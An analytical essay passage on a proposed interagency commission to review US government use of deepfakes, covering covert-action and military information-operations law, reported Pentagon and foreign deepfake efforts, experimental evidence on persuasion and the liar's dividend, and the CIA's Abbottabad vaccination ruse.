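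A Justice Department lawyer on the commission could confidently reject a fake surrender meant to set up an ambush, but could offer much less guidance on most peacetime fakes, where the law is undeveloped. Byman and colleagues warned in May 2024 that such law is "potentially permissive" for officials eager to use deepfakes. The commission would have to rely mostly on the other six questions for restraint.

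### Speed, representation and scope

Lostri doubted that so many people could reach a decision quickly enough in a crisis. Byman conceded that the first cases might take weeks or months, but expected later ones to go faster because officials could compare each request with earlier decisions and discuss only the differences. American reviews of plans to kill terrorist leaders changed in this way, from slow, high-level debates to a fairly efficient routine.

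The comparison is only partly reassuring, because routine makes officials faster but can also make them less careful. Byman said that the targeted killing reviews became routine "for better or worse". A commission that rarely approved deepfakes might also receive few requests, and so build up precedents slowly. Subrahmanian's partial answer was that the commission should study other countries' deepfakes. Linna suggested that officials discuss likely types of cases in advance.

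Byman raised a different problem without claiming to have solved it. The intelligence agencies have expertise on the adversary and the Justice Department on the law, but no agency is responsible for the public's trust in what it sees and hears. The authors propose that the civil society member help fill this gap. In their May 2024 article, they imagine a deepfake that shows a foreign dictator persecuting a minority. A voting-integrity group might point out that members of that minority in the United States would fear for their relatives and lobby Congress because of a lie. A health organisation might warn that people would trust the government less about vaccines if the deepfake were exposed.

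These are useful objections that a military planner could easily miss. But they come from two organisations, and the CSIS report suggests a single representative. That person could not consult the public about a secret operation, and if the White House made the choice, it could pick someone likely to agree with it. Byman told Lostri and colleagues that involving civil society "has its own difficulties" and that the question needed more research.

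Lostri also asked why the commission should review only deepfakes, when governments can deceive people in many other ways. Byman agreed that the process could cover all deliberate disinformation. The authors had focused on deepfakes because they are new and powerful and could damage Americans' faith in their government more than older methods could.

The narrower scope would keep the workload down, but it could leave out official AI-made propaganda that does not fake a person or an event. *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) describes La Tilde, a website that mixes personal finance guides with articles praising American military efforts in the region.

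## Existing rules, government practice and evidence on gains and costs

An American agency that wants to use a deepfake abroad already needs permission. Who must give it depends mostly on whether the CIA or the military would run the operation, and the military's rules are looser.

### The rules for covert action

US law defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government hides its role. A CIA deepfake of a foreign leader would normally count. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to determine first that the action is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy objective and important to national security. This determination, called a presidential finding, must be in writing and name every agency that takes a significant part. In an emergency, the president can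 decide first and produce the document within 48 hours. The president must normally report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins.

The same law prohibits covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Because the ban is worded in terms of intent, a fake meant to embarrass a foreign ruler in front of his own people does not seem to break it, even if the CIA knows that Americans will probably see it too.

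Since 2014 the law has also required officials to have a written plan for responding if a covert activity becomes public. But they can write the plan and go ahead anyway, and the law does not require them to consult the State Department or anyone who speaks for the American public.

A finding can also be broad enough to cover methods that nobody had in mind when the president signed it. The former White House lawyer thought the CIA alone could decide to use a deepfake under such a finding. But a retired US military leader told Byman and colleagues that a deepfake of a national leader "would need presidential approval under a finding from the White House".

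The lawyer has the better legal argument, because the statute does not require a new finding for each new technique. But the CIA could not always make the decision without telling anyone outside the agency. The president must notify Congress of any "significant undertaking" under an old finding, and when deciding what is significant, must consider whether disclosure could seriously damage diplomatic relations. A fake confession by Vladimir Putin would surely qualify, so the White House would have to know about it, though a fake of an obscure colonel might not qualify. Even for a fake of Putin, the law requires only that Congress be told of the plan, and no one outside the CIA has to agree to it.

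### The looser rules for the military

The covert action law exempts "traditional" military activities, but for years it was unclear whether these included secret online propaganda. Congress settled the question in 2019 with a provision, printed as a note to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, that counts clandestine military operations "in the information environment" as traditional military activities. The military can therefore run them on the authority of the secretary of defense, without a presidential finding. The provision also covers operations meant to influence people in places where there is no fighting.

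The retired officer's view is therefore a better account of how the government should treat a fake of a foreign leader than of what the law requires. If the Pentagon ran the operation, the president would not legally have to sign anything.

Congress usually learns about these operations afterward. When the commander of a regional or other major command approves a new plan for military information support operations (the official name for military propaganda aimed at foreigners), the U.S. Code gives the secretary of defense up to 48 hours after the plan's execution to notify the defense committees. The notice must describe the audience, tactics, cost and desired outcome. Congress also receives quarterly briefings and an annual report. It has barred the department from spending money on clandestine operations of this kind that are "designed to influence" the opinions of people in the United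 States. This ban has the same gap as the CIA's rule, because a fake designed for foreigners can still reach Americans.

The department does have to give that risk some attention. The 2019 law requires a senior Pentagon official to supervise a "rigorous" process for limiting Americans' exposure to material meant only for foreign audiences, and to set policies for coordinating with the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Of the existing rules, this one is the closest to a deepfake review, and it already covers two of the commission's concerns, domestic effects and diplomacy. But the official works for the department that wants to run the operation, and the law does not give the State Department a vote.

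The proposed commission would therefore change more for the military than for the CIA, except perhaps in wartime. If the president delegated approval to the secretary of defense during a conflict, as the 2024 report allows, decisions would be made at about the same level as they already are under the 2019 law, but with the commission's advice.

Recent Pentagon policy has not moved towards more review. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to go back to calling military information support operations "psychological operations", a term it had dropped in 2010 partly because of its bad connotations. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), issued under the department's new name, treats the two terms as interchangeable, so it does not loosen any legal limit. It also requires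 officials to revise the department's 2016 instruction on these operations by the end of September 2026.

Many practitioners think there is already too much review. Small Wars Journal describes riots starting while a request to counter a hostile rumour is still awaiting legal clearance. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that General Bryan Fenton, then head of US Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that the national security apparatus deserved an "F" for its information operations. The Information Professionals Association (2025) called for whole campaigns to be approved in advance, citing a 2018 change in cyber policy that cut decision times from months to days.

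These complaints are a bigger problem for a commission whose first cases might take months than for interagency review itself. The association still wanted the National Security Council to coordinate the faster approvals, within limits set by White House, Pentagon and State Department policy. A deepfake commission could handle low-risk categories in a similar way. Approving fakes of heads of state in advance would be harder, because the risk depends so much on the particular leader and moment.

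### What the US military has sought and done

There is good evidence that the US military has wanted deepfakes. Evidence that it has used one against a real person is another matter.

In October 2022 U.S. Special Operations Command, which runs the country's most secretive military units, added a section on influence operations to a public list of technology it hoped to buy. The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023) reported that the command wanted "next generation" deepfake video to spread messages through "non-traditional channels". It also wanted to take over internet-connected household devices to learn which messages local people might accept. Chris Meserole, who had co-written the Brookings brief two months earlier, told the outlet that any military or intelligence use of deepfakes needed "review and oversight". The brief's proposal could now be applied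 to a specific agency.

According to The Intercept (2024), a 76-page list from 2024 showed that Joint Special Operations Command wanted online personas that looked like unique people but did not exist, with photos good enough for an identity card and "selfie video" against matching fake backgrounds. According to the document, troops would use them to gather information from public forums. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) examines another document, in which Special Operations Command sought AI agents that could "increase the scale of influence operations" and help suppress dissenting arguments abroad. A spokesman replied that humans would oversee these systems and that the operations did not target the American public.

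These documents show that the command was interested in deepfakes from October 2022 to the summer of 2025, but not that it bought the technology or ever released a deepfake.

There is stronger evidence that the military has used fake people. In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed networks of fake accounts that promoted American interests abroad. The Verge reported that the companies' findings led the Pentagon to order a review of its influence operations on social media. At that stage the accounts were only "believed to be connected" to the military. The Intercept has since attributed them to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Some of the accounts had AI-generated profile pictures, though The Intercept's 2023 article on a related network said that network had not used deepfake videos.

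Reuters uncovered a more damaging campaign in 2024. Starting in 2020, the U.S. military had used fake accounts to turn people in the Philippines and elsewhere against China's Covid vaccine. Reuters found that American diplomats in the region had objected and that the military had gone ahead anyway. Although the campaign didn't need deepfakes, the dispute is the best real example of what the commission is for, because the diplomats who foresaw the harm had no power to stop it.

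The proposal also fits poorly with current practice. Byman and colleagues mostly imagine a single fake of a powerful person, such as a general or a president, while the military has mostly asked for large numbers of invented people. An invented person has no reputation to damage and cannot issue a denial, so the question about the target is of little use. The harm comes from thousands of small deceptions, which a commission that reviews one video at a time would struggle to judge.

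### Other governments

The CSIS report lists several cases from before 2025. A November 2023 video appeared to show Valery Zaluzhny, the head of Ukraine's armed forces, making a speech much like Zelenskyy's fake surrender, and many people blamed Russia. Venezuela's government reportedly used commercial software to create news presenters who praised the economy. These presenters did not impersonate anyone, so they too are closer to the American personas than to the fake Zaluzhny.

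The most relevant recent case is a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described the network in October 2025 and named it PRISONBREAK. The accounts were created in 2023, but almost all of their posts date from January 2025 onwards. When Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison on 23 June 2025, the network quickly posted an AI-generated video that seemed to show the explosion at the gate. Some news organisations shared the video before anyone noticed it was fake.

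The Citizen Lab concluded that the network's most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its close supervision. The researchers inferred this from timing and content after considering other explanations, but they did not prove it. If they are right, a democracy has already used a deepfake in war, and it was the type that some CSIS interviewees were most willing to accept, a fake picture of a real event. The Citizen Lab found little genuine engagement with the network's posts, although a few got tens of thousands of views.

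Fakes have also circulated about American forces. *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Collins, 2026) describes fake videos of strikes on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln and AI-made photos of F-35 fighters, and attributes such material to adversaries including Iran. A government's supporters can make such videos without its help, so the content alone is weak evidence of who was responsible. In August 2026 a Special Operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception could endanger operations and make a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). Special Operations had asked for similar tools over the previous years.

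It is unclear whether any government has adopted a review like the one Byman and colleagues proposed. The American statutes on covert action and military influence operations do not mention deepfakes, and neither does the December 2025 memo. A procedure could exist in secret, as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process did for four years. The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not ban the uses that the proposed review would cover.

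### Do deepfakes persuade people?

An agency seeking permission to use a deepfake would have to show that it is likely to work and that a less risky method would not work as well. Experiments are more useful for making this comparison than for showing that a deepfake is likely to work.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested 5,750 Americans in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. Some saw a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others got the same story as audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text fooled people about as often. The study ran in 2020, and today's deepfakes look far better. Video might therefore fool more people now, although viewers who would believe the written story don't need a perfect video to be fooled.

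AI-written propaganda gives a similar result. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main claims of propaganda articles. About 24 percent agreed without reading an article, 47 percent after reading real foreign propaganda and 44 percent after reading versions by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The GPT-3 versions were almost as persuasive as the real propaganda and much cheaper to produce. Reaching people is also harder than persuading them in a survey. Biddle notes that in May 2024 OpenAI reported on Iranian, Chinese and Russian campaigns that had used its tools and found that none had been particularly successful.

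For mass propaganda, the main gain from AI in these studies is therefore volume. That may be what Special Operations Command wants, but volume doesn't help an agency that plans to show Putin a single video of a disloyal general. Nobody has run such experiments on heads of state. Unlike the survey participants, Putin has an intelligence service that can examine the file and question the general. But the agency might know whom he already suspects and could make a fake that confirms his suspicion. The experiments don't show which of these matters more, but they do give a commission good reason to ask why the agency needs a video when a forged letter might be enough.

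### Does the liar's dividend exist?

The harms are harder to measure, because most of them would come from people who stop believing true things. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran the main test of the liar's dividend, five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, then read a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. This false claim won more support than apologising or staying silent when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen video of it.

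This is partly reassuring for anyone who worries that video has already lost its value as evidence, but the experiments ended before 2024, and people may doubt video more as they see more convincing fakes. The false claims also did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

A deepfake can reduce trust in news on social media even if it fails to deceive people. In a British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted such news less.

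Neither study tested the situation that most worries Byman and colleagues, in which the public learns that its own government makes deepfakes and the government then has to vouch for a real video. The harm this would do is unknown. For a fake shown only to Putin, the harm also depends on how likely the fake is to leak, which experiments like these cannot estimate.

### The CIA's vaccination ruse

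The best measurement of what happens after a leak comes from an older deception, a vaccination drive that the CIA organised in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. It took place before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, and the CIA hoped to get DNA from children in his compound. Byman and colleagues call it a polio programme, but the Guardian article they cite, by Saeed Shah, describes a drive against hepatitis B. The mistake is common, perhaps because polio workers suffered so much from the reaction to the leak.

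Shah's article appeared in July 2011, about ten weeks after the raid. The Taliban used the story to argue that vaccinators were spies. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later measured the effect on vaccination rates in *In Vaccines We Trust?*. They compared children due for routine vaccinations before and after the news broke, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. They expected the Taliban's message to be more persuasive where this support was higher. If vaccination rates fell further in those districts, and the districts' rates had not already been diverging, the news was the likely cause.

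After the CIA's false vaccination campaign, childhood vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between districts) of extra support for Islamist parties. Children missed vaccines against diseases such as polio and measles. The CIA had not used those vaccines, so distrust had spread from its false campaign to genuine ones.

The study measures the combined effect of the disclosure and the Taliban's propaganda, so it does not show how much harm the disclosure would have done alone. This hardly matters for a commission, because an adversary will nearly always exploit an exposed deception. A more serious weakness in the comparison with deepfakes is that the CIA had misused vaccination itself, which gave parents a specific reason to fear the next vaccinator. A deepfake of a Russian general would give nobody such a reason to refuse a measles vaccine.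 The warning in the May 2024 article that an exposed deepfake could hurt vaccination at home therefore depends on a less direct chain of distrust than the one in Pakistan. The study also does not cover Americans' trust in their own government.

The ruse was secret and aimed at a single household, yet it affected children all over Pakistan once the story came out. This undermines the idea that a small audience makes an operation safe. An official weighing the fake video for Putin should count the people who would hear about it later as well as its intended viewer.

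In May 2014 the White House told the deans of several public health schools that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. The CIA's director had ordered this the year before, as a flat ban with no case-by-case weighing. Byman and colleagues cite the vaccination ruse as a sign of what democracies will risk, but the ban shows that a democracy can also give up a method of deception altogether, at least after it has seen the harm.
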